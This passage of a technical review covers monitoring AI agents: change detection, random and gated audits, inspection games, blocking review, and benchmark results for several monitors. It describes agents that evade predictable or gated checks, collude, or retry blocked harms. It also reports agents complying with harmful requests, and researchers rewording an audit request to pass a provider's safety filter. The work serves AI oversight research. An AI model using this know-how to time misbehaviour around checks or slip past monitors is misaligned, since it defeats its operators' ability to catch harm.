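Researchers have started to apply this to language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point at which a model starts making things up. At the same false alarm rate, a learned version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to raise the alarm in the cases it caught, while a simple token-by-token detector took 31. Some of that gain may come from a better classifier rather than from the running total. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms to working agents and uses a model as judge only when a case needs escalating. A running total can therefore serve as the gate, which gives a gated monitor some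 memory with little extra computation.

The main difficulty is that the rule requires a statistical model of harmful behaviour, which nobody has for AI agents. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes tests for cases where the behaviour after the change is unknown, but these generally require keeping all past observations or a long window of them. A wrong guess about harmful behaviour can greatly delay detection. If the monitor actually rates harmful steps as slightly more normal than average, the total keeps returning to zero, and the delay can exceed the time to a false alarm, as *Many Steps into One* notes.

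The simple formula also assumes that steps are independent, but an agent's steps aren't. An agent whose test fails will edit the code and run the test again, so ten runs in a row are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The eight-step alarm is therefore close to a best case. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of change detection for deployed models, but suggests comparing each observation with what the earlier ones would lead one to expect.

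### Looking at one step in ten

Now suppose the monitor runs only at every tenth step. How much that slows it down depends mostly on what it reads when it runs. With the same evidence of 0.5 per harmful step and the same threshold of 4, the delays are:

| Monitor | Harmful steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| Runs at every step, keeps a running total | 8 |
| Runs at every tenth step, reads the log since the last check | 8 to 17 |
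| Runs at every tenth step, reads only that step, keeps a running total | 71 to 80 |
| Runs at every step, no memory | No alarm |

The ranges depend on where in the ten-step cycle the harm begins. A checkpoint monitor that reads the log detects harm at most nine steps later than a continuous monitor, while one that only samples takes about ten times as long as the continuous monitor. The monitor that reads the log needs fewer verdicts but still has to read the whole session once, so it saves less than its number of audits suggests.

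A monitor's past observations can also determine when it looks next. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a rule with two thresholds. The monitor tracks the probability that something has already gone wrong, raises an alarm when it goes above the upper threshold, and stops looking while it is below the lower one. During that time, the probability rises at an assumed rate until it reaches the lower threshold and the monitor looks again. With a 1% chance per step of something going wrong and a lower threshold of 20%, the first look at a new session comes at step 24. For moderate false alarm rates and normally distributed data, the rule's detection delay was within 10% of the full monitor's, with less than half the observations. It also did much better than skipping observations on a fixed schedule.

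That version needs an assumption about how often things go wrong. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, developed a version that doesn't, and found that it performed better than skipping observations at random. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, extended the approach to cases where the changed behaviour is known only to belong to some family, provided the family has a least favourable member to design for.

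For agents, this suggests reviewing more closely once a session starts to look odd. But these methods rely on a change persisting until somebody notices it. They suit an agent that drifts, but they don't protect against a single command that deletes a database while the session looks normal. Such a command still has to be on the list of checkpoints.

### An agent that can predict the checks

They also assume that harm doesn't depend on the inspection schedule. This assumption fails if the agent, or an attacker directing it, can work out when inspections will happen.

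This problem arose in arms control in the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later applications of such models to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

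In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. There are *n* periods. The smuggler acts in one, and the inspector can inspect in only one. The smuggler sees the inspection as it happens. If the inspector always picks the same period, the smuggler picks another and the chance of detection is zero, so the inspector has to randomise.

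Let *V*(*n*) be the chance of detection when both sides play as well as they can. At the start of the first period, the chances are:

| | Smuggler acts now | Smuggler waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | 1 | 0 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | *V*(*n* − 1) |

If the inspector inspects now with probability *p*, a smuggler who acts now is caught with probability *p*, and one who waits is caught with probability (1 − *p*)*V*(*n* − 1). The inspector does best by making these probabilities equal, which gives *V*(*n*) = *V*(*n* − 1)/(1 + *V*(*n* − 1)). An inspection with one period left is certain to work, so *V*(1) = 1, which gives *V*(2) = 1/2, *V*(3) = 1/3, and in general *V*(*n*) = 1/*n*. The best schedule gives every period the same chance of inspection. With *k* inspections, the detection probability rises to *k*/*n*.

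Random checks alone are therefore weak. Twenty random audits over 200 actions would catch a single harmful action 10% of the time with a perfect reviewer, and 8.5% of the time with the thorough reviewer from the example. The gated monitor caught 76.5%, but only because the harmful actions were not chosen to avoid the gate. If an agent learned which actions the gate skips and did harm only through those, the gated monitor's recall would be zero.

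Suppose the operator adds two random audits per session, drawn from the 180 actions that the gate skips. For harm that occurs independently of the gate, recall rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. For an agent that avoids the gate, it rises from zero to 0.9% in one session, and the chance of detection grows if the behaviour continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for an auditor who inspects *m* of *n* controls and spots a fault in an inspected control with probability *d*. Over *c* rounds, the chance of finding a given fault is 1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)*ᶜ*. In its example, an auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls with *d* = 0.8 has a 32% chance of finding the fault in one round and a 69% chance after three. With two random audits of 180 actions and *d* = 0.85, an agent that misbehaves once in every session has a 61% chance of being detected within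 100 sessions.

Random checks are worth adding to fixed ones to find repeated misbehavior, but they offer almost no protection against a single disaster. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends the combination, partly so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". That is true when the checks cover only some of the routes to harm. But if every push is reviewed and pushing is the only way to reach the shared code, the agent gains nothing from knowing the schedule. The operator needs randomness only for the actions that the budget can't cover.

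Random checks also let the operator see what the gate misses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) includes hidden random reviews of outputs that the auditor didn't flag, so that the person in charge can still see missed errors. But when harm is rare, two audits per session would take a very long time to produce a useful estimate of the gate's recall.

In the human cases, much of the benefit of inspection comes from deterrence. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. The real checks worked less well, partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von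 Stengel, 2014) shows that if an inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

It is much less clear what would serve as the fine for an AI agent. An operator can shut an agent down or retrain it, but that deters only an agent that anticipates this and prefers to avoid it. An attacker who plants instructions in web pages loses almost nothing when a monitor blocks one attempt. Operators should therefore rely on the chance of detection and treat any deterrence as a bonus. Von Stengel's result also suggests hiding how much of the inspection budget is left, since nothing deters the other side once it knows that no inspections remain.

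### Waiting for a verdict or repairing the damage

In the customs game, an inspection reveals only what happens in its own period. A monitor with a complete log can instead cover every action in a session with one review at the end, but by then some of the damage may be permanent.

Avenhaus and Okada show that when late detection does no extra harm, the inspector has no reason to raise an alarm before the last stage, because waiting only adds information. This is a good argument for reviewing reversible actions in one pass over the whole session after it ends.

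For other actions, the operator has to weigh the waiting time against the damage. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *r* the reviewer's recall, and *L* the loss if the action runs and nobody repairs anything. Let *u* be the share of that loss that is beyond repair by the time an after-the-fact review would finish. If the reviewer catches a harmful action before it runs, the operator avoids all of *L*. If the reviewer catches it afterwards, the operator still loses *uL*. Blocking review is therefore worthwhile when

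*p* × *r* × *u* × *L* > *w*,

where *w* is the cost of making the agent wait, including the trouble caused when the reviewer blocks something harmless.

The following figures are invented, with *p* = 1/1,000 and *r* = 0.85 throughout, and all costs are in working time:

| Action | Loss (*L*) | Beyond repair (*u*) | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the sandbox | 1 hour | 0% | None |
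| Push to a branch that colleagues check before release | 10 hours | 5% | 1.5 seconds |
| Push to a branch that deploys automatically | 10 hours | 50% | 15 seconds |
| Delete a database that has no backup | 1,000 hours | 100% | 51 minutes |

If a model takes ten seconds to review an action, it should hold the last two until it has reviewed them and review the rest after they run. Only the deletion justifies waiting twenty minutes for a person. Holding every action in a 200-action session for ten seconds would add 33 minutes, compared with about three minutes for 20 actions, so a continuous monitor should usually let most actions run while it reviews them.

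The operator can also change *u*. If the harness holds an email in an outbox for five minutes, the agent can keep working during a review that finishes in that time. A backup would lower *u* for the database. Lowering *u* is harder for leaked secrets, because the operator can change a stolen password but can't undo the exposure of files someone has already read with it.

When the loss grows steadily until somebody notices, the timing of the checks also matters. Avenhaus considers a facility that gets a thorough inspection at the end of the year and one interim check before that. If the operators can see the interim check and it never makes mistakes, the best time for it is halfway through the year. A violation can then go unnoticed for half a year, whether it starts at the beginning or just after the check. If the operators can't see the check, the inspector should choose a random time in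 roughly the first 63% of the year, which reduces the expected time to detection to about 37% of a year. An agent can see a blocking review because it has to wait for it, but it can't see a monitor that reads a copy of the log, so such a monitor can benefit from random timing.

Late detection also means more work to undo, especially when agents build on one another's output. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) schedules a limited number of audits to control how much must be undone. Each step's weight is the time since its agent was last audited, multiplied by the number of steps that could be affected (the step itself and everything that depends on it). The scheduler places audits where they do most to stop unchecked work from being used in later steps. Each audit covers the work since the previous one, and if it finds a problem, the system undoes only that work.

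In a simple chain of ten steps that have all gone equally long without an audit, this method would put a single audit at step 4. Auditing earlier would let too much unchecked work accumulate afterwards, and auditing later would let early errors spread further. In experiments, Wang and colleagues came close to the performance of an unattacked system while using 17% to 41% fewer tokens than heavier methods. An agent could predict this schedule, but that would only delay review, because each audit covers everything since the last one.

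A running total can also improve the decision about blocking. CUSUM on its own suits harm that the operator can undo, because in the earlier example seven harmful steps ran before the alarm at the eighth. But the total is informative before it reaches the threshold. A total of 2 means that the recent steps are about seven times as likely in a session that has gone wrong as in a normal one, which would raise *p* from 0.1% to roughly 0.7%. The longest acceptable wait for a push to the branch that colleagues check would then rise from 1.5 seconds to about 11, enough to justify a ten-second blocking review.

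## Experiments comparing selected and complete review

Zhang and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether a gate is worth using. They had one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review the same recorded sessions with and without a gate, and compared what it caught.

### The recorded sessions

The recordings come from a benchmark introduced in *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025). The agent works in a container with a shell, a browser and local copies of sites such as GitLab, and it can message simulated colleagues, some of whom want it to do something harmful. In one task, a fired employee asks it to make a private code repository public, and several models complied. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o generate variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. The seven models they tested behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the runs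 that got far enough to face the risk.

Each run has two labels, one from a script that checks the final state of the files and websites for specific damage and one from GPT-4.1, which judges the trajectory. GPT-4.1 was more lenient than human raters. On a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, the raters called 72% unsafe and GPT-4.1 only 36%, partly because it missed agents that carried out an unsafe request without saying they agreed to it.

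Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs on which both labels agreed, which left 303, about a fifth of four models' attempts at the 356 tasks. The remaining unsafe runs are the blatant ones, which probably raises recall for any monitor. Some of the "safe" runs may contain harm that both labels missed, so a few false positives could be correct detections. These problems affect the absolute rates more than the comparison, since both designs were tested on the same runs.

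The researchers used 154 runs for development and kept 149 for the test, 81 of them unsafe. No task appears in both sets.

### How a model wrote the gate

The gate uses two kinds of rules. A single-event rule checks only the pending action, for example whether it is a file edit or a shell command containing a certain pattern. A sequence rule also requires a match earlier in the session, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context before an outbound transfer. A sequence rule works like Schneider's two-state automaton, except that a match calls the reviewer instead of halting the agent.

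When a rule fires, the reviewer reads the task, the most recent records and a description of the rule, and answers "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". Once a run has one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, the system blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 also wrote the rules:

1. It started from a single rule that sent every action capable of changing something or sending information out to the reviewer, along with a generic audit prompt.
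2. It read examples of missed harmful runs and wrongly flagged harmless ones, and proposed new rules and a new prompt.
3. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised the score *J* on 80 of the development runs.
4. They did this for five rounds.

The score is

*J* = recall − false positive rate − λ × *C*/*C*₀,

where *C* is the average number of tokens per run, *C*₀ is the same figure for the starting configuration, and λ is 0.1. At that setting, eliminating the starting configuration's entire token bill would be worth ten percentage points of recall. Tuning raised *J* from 0.325 to 0.829, and cheaper auditing accounts for only about 0.05 of the gain. So although the system is meant to save tokens, the tuning mostly improved detection.

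*J* also weights one percentage point of false positives and one point of lost recall equally, which gives false alarms too little weight if harmful sessions are rare.

### What the gate cost

The test produced these results:

| Configuration | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action audited | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |
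| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |

The tuned gate lowered recall by about nine points, halved the false positives and used less than a third of the tokens. An audit took about 6,000 tokens either way, so the gate saved tokens by auditing less often. Unlike in the made-up example with equal budgets, the saved tokens were not used for longer or more careful audits. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether doing so would close the recall gap.

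The gap may also be partly chance. Full review caught 66 unsafe runs and the tuned gate 59. Since full review alone caught ten, the other counts follow:

| | Tuned gate flagged it | Tuned gate missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Full review flagged it | 56 | 10 |
| Full review missed it | 3 | 12 |

Only the 13 runs on which the designs disagree help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur about 9% of the time (exact two-sided *p* ≈ 0.09). Several models attempted the same tasks, so the runs are not fully independent, and the evidence is probably a little weaker than this *p*-value implies. If the true split is close to the observed one, detecting it reliably would require about twice as many unsafe runs.

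The drop in false positives is even less certain, because the number of flagged safe runs fell only from eight to four. Even if all four were among the eight, *p* would be 0.125. On development runs held back for validation, the same tuned gate wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs, about four times its rate on the test. Some harmless runs there were repeatedly judged "suspicious". The false positive rate evidently depends a lot on the mix of tasks.

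Recall also varied, from 95.0% on the runs used for tuning to 78.0% on the validation runs and 72.8% on the test. Most of the validation tasks had also appeared in tuning, with a different model as the agent, so the test figure is the best guide to recall on new tasks.

Skipped actions account for five of the ten extra misses. Two of the five were browser clicks, which the benchmark records by element number, not button text, so no rule could have determined what the agent was clicking. Better logging might fix that without changing the gate. If the gate had sent all five actions to the reviewer and the reviewer had caught them, recall would have been 79%.

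### The role of the prompt

The untuned gate sent 81% as many actions to the reviewer as full review did, but it caught less than half as many unsafe runs. It skipped actions it classified as unable to change anything or send anything out. Those actions seem unlikely to have held most of the evidence, so a worse audit prompt is a more likely explanation for the missed runs.

Tuning changed the prompt as well as the rules, and Zhang and colleagues do not state which prompt full review used. It may have been the longer, tuned prompt, because full review and the tuned gate both read about 2,600 cached tokens per audit, while the untuned gate read about 1,000. Cached tokens are text that the model has recently processed, such as standing instructions, which providers bill at a lower rate. They can also include parts of the trajectory, so the counts are only a hint.

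If full review and the tuned gate used the same prompt, the difference in their recall mostly reflects what each reviewed, and the untuned gate's 37% is little evidence about gating. If full review used the generic prompt, the better prompt helped only the gated version, and gating itself lowers recall by more than nine points. Running full review with each prompt would settle the question.

### Why the reviewer raised the alarm

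The provider's safety filter blocked some audit requests, usually because the trajectory contained something harmful. The researchers counted each blocked request as a flag. In one case, the filter blocked the audit of a task whose instructions included taking screenshots "silently" every few seconds. Using a neutral audit prompt did not get the request through, but deleting the word "silently" did.

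Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity checks make it possible to sort the unsafe runs by what flagged them:

| What flagged the unsafe run | Every action audited | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
| A "malicious" verdict | 36 | 37 |
| Only a refusal | 14 | 14 |
| Only three "suspicious" verdicts | 16 | 8 |
| Nothing | 15 | 22 |

The reviewer called fewer than half of the unsafe runs malicious under either design. Refusals added 14 detections under each, and without them recall would fall to 64.2% for full review and 55.6% for the gate. Those are lower bounds, since auditing stopped at a refusal and the reviewer might have flagged some of the runs later. Failing closed by counting refusals as detections is sensible for an operator, but part of the measured recall therefore comes from one provider's filter, and another reviewing model could score quite differently.

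Full review's advantage comes entirely from adding up suspicious verdicts. Without that rule, the two designs are nearly tied at 61.7% and 63.0%, and the gate still has fewer false positives (4.4% against 7.4%). Reaching three suspicious verdicts takes at least three audits, but gated runs averaged only 2.33, so the gate loses much of the benefit of a running total such as CUSUM.

An operator with a gate could try flagging after two suspicious verdicts, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that version. The existing rule already produced inconsistent results. It added eight catches and one false alarm to the tuned gate's totals on the test, but two catches and five false alarms on the validation runs.

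### Two simulated attacks

Zhang and colleagues also built two small systems of cooperating agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. In one, an outsider messages the system's public-facing agent and tries to get it to reveal a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent inside the system tries to get another agent to destroy a data store, presenting this as routine maintenance. They recorded ten attacks and ten harmless runs for each system.

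Both designs caught all 20 attacks at the harmful step and raised no false alarms. The gate cut audits per run from 14.8 to 2.4 in the key scenario and from 6.5 to 0.5 in the other. It also reduced token use by 82% and 86%, respectively.

These cases were easy for a gate. The harm passed through one obvious action, and the harmless runs contained almost nothing like it, so the gate fired only once across all of them. It would probably fire more often in an ordinary company, where administrators delete data stores for good reasons. Catching ten out of ten is also compatible with a true recall as low as about 70%. The cases show how much an operator can save when most work is routine, but they are weak evidence about what a gate misses.

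### A gate that starts from the task

Zhang and colleagues' gate lists what looks risky, so it skips anything its rules don't cover. A gate can instead list what the task needs and send everything else to review. Shavit (2026) tested this approach in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, using recorded AgentDojo runs that contained planted instructions meant to redirect the agent.

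Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted tools and argument values and, where it matters, the order of calls. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. A reasoning model reviews the calls that don't fit, with access to the request, the plan and earlier calls but not to the tools' output.

The strictest version of the plan check, used without a reviewer, reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%. It also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Shavit then exempted the 44 of 69 tools that only read the user's own mail, files or calendar. This did not change the share of attacks that reached a harmful step. Exempting the tool that fetches web pages let more attacks through, because data can be sent out in a web address.

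This supports the idea behind checkpoints, that a monitor can ignore many actions without losing anything. It fits AgentDojo particularly well because nearly all of its successful attacks end with the agent writing or sending something. Exempting read actions from review would be riskier under a policy that forbids the reading itself.

With reads exempt and the order requirement dropped, 27.6% of harmless tasks still had a flagged call, and review only reduced that to 21.1%. The reviewer cleared none of the more than 200 harmful calls it saw, but it upheld about three quarters of the false alarms. Shavit did not compare this with a model that reviews every call, so the experiment shows how one gate performs but not what it loses relative to complete review.

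### What a tool call hides

Even an audit of every tool call misses what a command does while it runs. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that tracks a command's effects in the operating system and pauses any process that attempts a sensitive operation. The monitor applies fixed rules to clear cases, reuses earlier decisions from a cache, and sends the rest to a language model for review.

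In tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system handled 4,990 such events. Rules settled 56%, the cache 14%, and the model 30%. Hu and colleagues also ran a version without the tracing, in which the model reviewed every tool call. They counted a defence as successful if it stopped all harmful operations without stopping the task. Across 60 attack scenarios and four models, the traced version succeeded 79.6% of the time and the tool-call version 29.2%.

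Selective review of detailed events beat complete review of tool calls by a wide margin, but it required about three times as many model queries, 2.8 per tool call. It did better because it had better information. If somebody has tampered with a common program, the command that runs it looks normal, and only the trace shows what the program does. All the scenarios contain attacks, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

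The traced version's success rate also depended on the model. It was 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both agent and reviewer, and 61.7% with GPT-4 Turbo.

Pausing a process for too long makes the tool call fail, so Hu and colleagues gave each process an audit budget of 110 seconds, about 90% of the time the agent would wait for a tool. Once a process uses up its budget, the system stops pausing it and only keeps a log. The processes that trigger the most auditing therefore move from blocking review to after-the-fact review. An operator who considers the protection more important than finishing the task could have the system stop the process at that point.

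### Violations that no single step contains

The rule about secrets was one example of a policy that no check of single steps can enforce. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe four kinds of violation that escape such checks, mostly with examples from insurance:

- **Cumulative sum violation.** A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is allowed, but the total is not.
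- **Threshold laundering.** A manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The system checks when the file shows $210,000, and another $75,000 arrives later. Nothing repeats the check.
- **Authority creep.** A case with three or more exceptions needs escalation, and this one has four. Several agents each make a defensible decision to merge or dismiss one, and the step that decides on escalation counts one exception.
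- **Context collapse.** Each agent accurately summarises what it received, but after several summaries the record no longer resembles the original case.

A check at the right moment would help if the reviewer went back to the original evidence. In the insurance example, a single checkpoint just before the quote goes out would catch the extra $75,000 if the reviewer recalculated the total from that evidence. Kurady and colleagues give no data on how often such violations happen, so the examples show that the problem can happen but not that it is common.

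Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, measured how well monitors detect such violations. They wanted to check old sessions against new policies without rereading the sessions each time. One model reads a session once and writes a ledger, a plain account of what the agent did, without being given the policies that will come later. Another model then checks the ledger alone against each policy.

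They tried this on 900 recorded sessions from three benchmarks and scored monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a session that broke the policy as more suspicious than one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hardest policies combined several facts, such as "do not email anyone the user did not mention". On one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the results for these were:

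| What the monitor read | AUC |
|---|---|
| A list of tool calls and key details, made by a script | 0.624 |
| The full session | 0.706 |
| The full session, with a larger model | 0.713 |
| The ledger | 0.777 |

The script's list did much better on policies that forbid a single action. On another benchmark, τ-bench, it scored 0.963 on these policies, compared with 0.938 for the ledger. But the list left out the user's messages, and it scored only 0.496 on τ-bench policies that combined facts.

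More surprisingly, the ledger scored higher than the full session it was made from. Attaching the full action log to the ledger lowered the score on the SHADE-Arena policies in the table from 0.777 to 0.691. Like Anthropic's result with its auto mode reviewer, this suggests that extra text can distract a model even when that text contains the answer. The ledger's advantage may be partly limited to small models that read without much reasoning. When Nagarajan and colleagues had the model list the relevant actions before deciding, they could no longer detect a difference between the ledger and the full session.

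A ledger also saves tokens if an operator has several policies to check separately. Eight checks on a SHADE-Arena session took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it. Rereading the session for each check took 240,000. For a single check, rereading took slightly fewer tokens than using a ledger.

The danger is what Kurady and colleagues call context collapse. One type of ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount that a spending policy needed. In sessions where agents operated a computer, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and the ledger scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full session. The ledger also did worse on policies about the content of messages. An operator should therefore keep the original log and use the ledger as a quick way to search it.

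Harm can also be spread across agents. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on live teams of agents, one that judged each action alone and one that also remembered earlier actions. On a coding task, the monitors cut a single compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points. They gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded, even with a memory of earlier actions.

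### Differences between reviewers

A model still has to judge the actions a monitor selects, and models vary widely in how well they do this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of AI output, half of which showed misbehaviour. Each bad example had a good counterpart for the same task, so a model could not succeed by reacting to the topic. The share of misbehaviour missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, depending on the model. This range is much wider than the nine-point gap between full and gated review, so an operator may gain more from first testing a few reviewing models than from choosing between the two designs.

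Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The prompt could shift this balance in either direction. When Yang and colleagues asked models to quote evidence of any misbehaviour, the models caught more plain safety violations but also flagged many more harmless answers. The same request helped little with bias or flattery, which can be spread through an answer without appearing in any one line.

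Training a monitor on known problems did not prepare it well for other kinds. Training cut a small model's miss rate for one class of safety violations in code from 59% to zero, but raised its miss rate for code that gamed its task to 86%. Even after training on the full dataset, the model missed 70% of unseen cases of gaming, up from 49% before training. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller drop in recall between tuning and testing.

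*AutoMonitor-Bench* covers question answering, code and reasoning problems. It is best read as a measure of how much a reviewer's judgement can vary when the reviewer has all the information it needs. It does not compare reviewing one step with reviewing a whole session, and most of its samples are much shorter than a day of agent work.

### What a replay leaves out

A replayed agent never reacts to the monitor, but how much this matters depends on what the monitor does. Zhang and colleagues' system doesn't intervene until it flags a run, and then it terminates the run. Up to that point, a recorded session should match a live one, apart from delays, as long as the agent doesn't know about the monitor. Replay therefore distorts their recall figures less than it would those of a system that blocks one action and lets the agent continue.

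An agent may try another approach after a monitor blocks its action, as Hu and colleagues saw in live runs. When their monitor blocked a command that deleted a whole set of folders at once, the agent collected the folders and deleted them one by one, which was safer. Another agent tried to install a tool to read a PDF. When the monitor blocked this, the agent tried to build the tool from source code, and it gave up after a second block. A replay would have recorded one flag in each case and missed the safer deletion in the first and the failed task in the second.

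Shavit had to assume that a blocked agent finds no other route to the same harm. If some blocked agents do find one, the real rate of successful attacks is higher than the rate measured in the replay. The difference could be larger for a gated monitor than for a complete one, because an agent's second attempt may use an action that the gate doesn't select. Attackers who study a monitor and adapt to it make the problem worse.

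A replay can also count catches that came too late. Zhang and colleagues counted an unsafe run as caught if the reviewer flagged it at any point. One of the five actions that their gate skipped was the agent's final report, by which time the damage may already be done. The first two actions also run before the reviewer can collect three suspicious verdicts. Full review's lead in recall may therefore overstate how much more harm it would prevent. Researchers could test this on the same recordings by counting only flags raised before the harmful action.

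A further difficulty is that old recordings test monitors on mistakes that newer agents may no longer make, and leave out whatever goes wrong in the much longer sessions that newer agents can handle. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' test were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and full review needed only about eight audits per run. When Shavit tried a small live test with a current agent, none of the attacks worked even without a defence, so the monitor had nothing to stop.

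## Measurements of time and compute

Zhang and colleagues measured the savings from gating in tokens. Token counts don't measure how long an agent waits for a verdict or how the monitor's compute compares with the agent's. Measurements of both vary enormously. Checking one action can take half a minute or a few microseconds, depending mostly on whether the monitor is a language model.

### When the monitor is a language model

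*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports timings for a monitor built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Before each action, the monitor read the session so far, including the agent's reasoning, and checked whether the action was authorised. A call took about 33 seconds on an H100 GPU, and one call in ten took 55 seconds or more. The agents' turns took 5.8 to 30 seconds. Excluding tool time, an agent that had to wait for this monitor would spend more than half of each session waiting.

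Most of the 33 seconds probably went into writing. A language model can take in a long text in one pass, but it generates its answer one token at a time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a small reviewer that gives a verdict and a short reason for every tool call, and compares it with Llama Guard, a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". The three monitors line up by how much they write:

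| Monitor | Tokens written per call | Time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3 | 0.15 s |
| Safety Sentry | 78 | 1.57 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 1,823 | 33 s |

The two slower monitors both took roughly 20 milliseconds per output token, although they ran on different GPUs. Shortening the monitor's output is therefore the first thing to try for faster reviews. But Llama Guard's output includes no reasons, so whoever handles its alarms has to go through the whole record again.

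*TraceLab* (2026) contains timings for 253,391 tool calls that Codex made during real coding work. The calls took 418 hours in total. Delaying each call by 33 seconds would have added about 2,300 hours, while Safety Sentry's delay of 1.57 seconds would have added about 110 hours.

Fayyazi and colleagues also compared the compute used by a monitor call with that used by an agent's whole turn. They tested two dense agents, which use every parameter to process every token, and two mixture-of-experts agents, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Gemma-4, for instance, uses 8 of its 128 experts, so it needs much less compute than its size suggests. At best, with caching, a monitor call took 4 to 8 times the compute of a dense agent's turn and 41 to 64 times that of a mixture-of-experts agent's turn.

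The higher ratios mainly reflect how little compute those agents use. When Qwen3.8 monitored itself, the ratio was 4 because the monitor processed about four times as many tokens as the agent in a turn. The ratio would be low if the same monitor watched a much larger agent.

Batching, which means processing many calls together, reduces the GPU time per call but doesn't shorten the wait for results. With 24 calls in a batch, each used 3.2 seconds of GPU time, about a tenth as much as before, but the whole batch would take about 76 seconds to finish on a single GPU.

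Checks written in ordinary code run much faster than model judges. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a check for tool calls that rest on something the agent made up. The check compares each call with the actual workspace, and took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, while model judges in the same evaluation took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar gap in latency between a set of 170 rules (about 2 milliseconds) and a model judge (about 1.3 seconds). The rules missed 5.4% of the actions they should have blocked. Sending everything they didn't block to the model reduced that to 0.8% but raised the false positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. Yang wrote both the rules and the test scenarios, so the rules would probably miss more on other scenarios.

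### How an activation readout works

Rules are fast but catch only what somebody thought to write down. An activation readout is also fast, and it learns from examples. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds to it. The readout that Fayyazi and colleagues built uses those numbers as follows:

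1. The agent finishes its reasoning for the turn but has not yet written the tool call.
2. The system takes the residual stream at the last token of that reasoning, at five depths between halfway and 90% of the way through the network.
3. It computes a weighted sum at each depth, *f*(φ) = *w*·φ + *b*, where φ is the list of numbers and *w* and *b* are learned.
4. It puts the five sums on a common scale and averages them. If the result exceeds a threshold, it flags the action.

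The weights come from a standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

μ₁ is the average state before an unauthorised action, μ₀ is the average state before a permitted one, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. Dividing out that variation keeps numbers that always fluctuate a lot from dominating the score.

The examples come from CAPE-Bench, a set of simulated office tasks that Fayyazi and colleagues built. In one task, a user wants last week's sales figures. The export tool requires an access token, and the agent finds one that belongs to a colleague and is marked as personal. Using that token is a violation. Each task is paired with a version in which one fact differs and the same action is allowed.

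The classifier trains on both versions, so it can't succeed just by recognising actions that look risky. The researchers set its threshold to flag 10% of the risky but authorised actions.

### Detection scores

Fayyazi and colleagues scored the readout on 43,210 new decisions and the model monitor on 3,424 of them. Their measure was AUC, as in the ledger experiment, but for single actions instead of whole sessions. The last column compares the two on the same decisions:

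| Unauthorised actions compared with | Readout | Model monitor | Difference on shared decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.928 | +0.027 |
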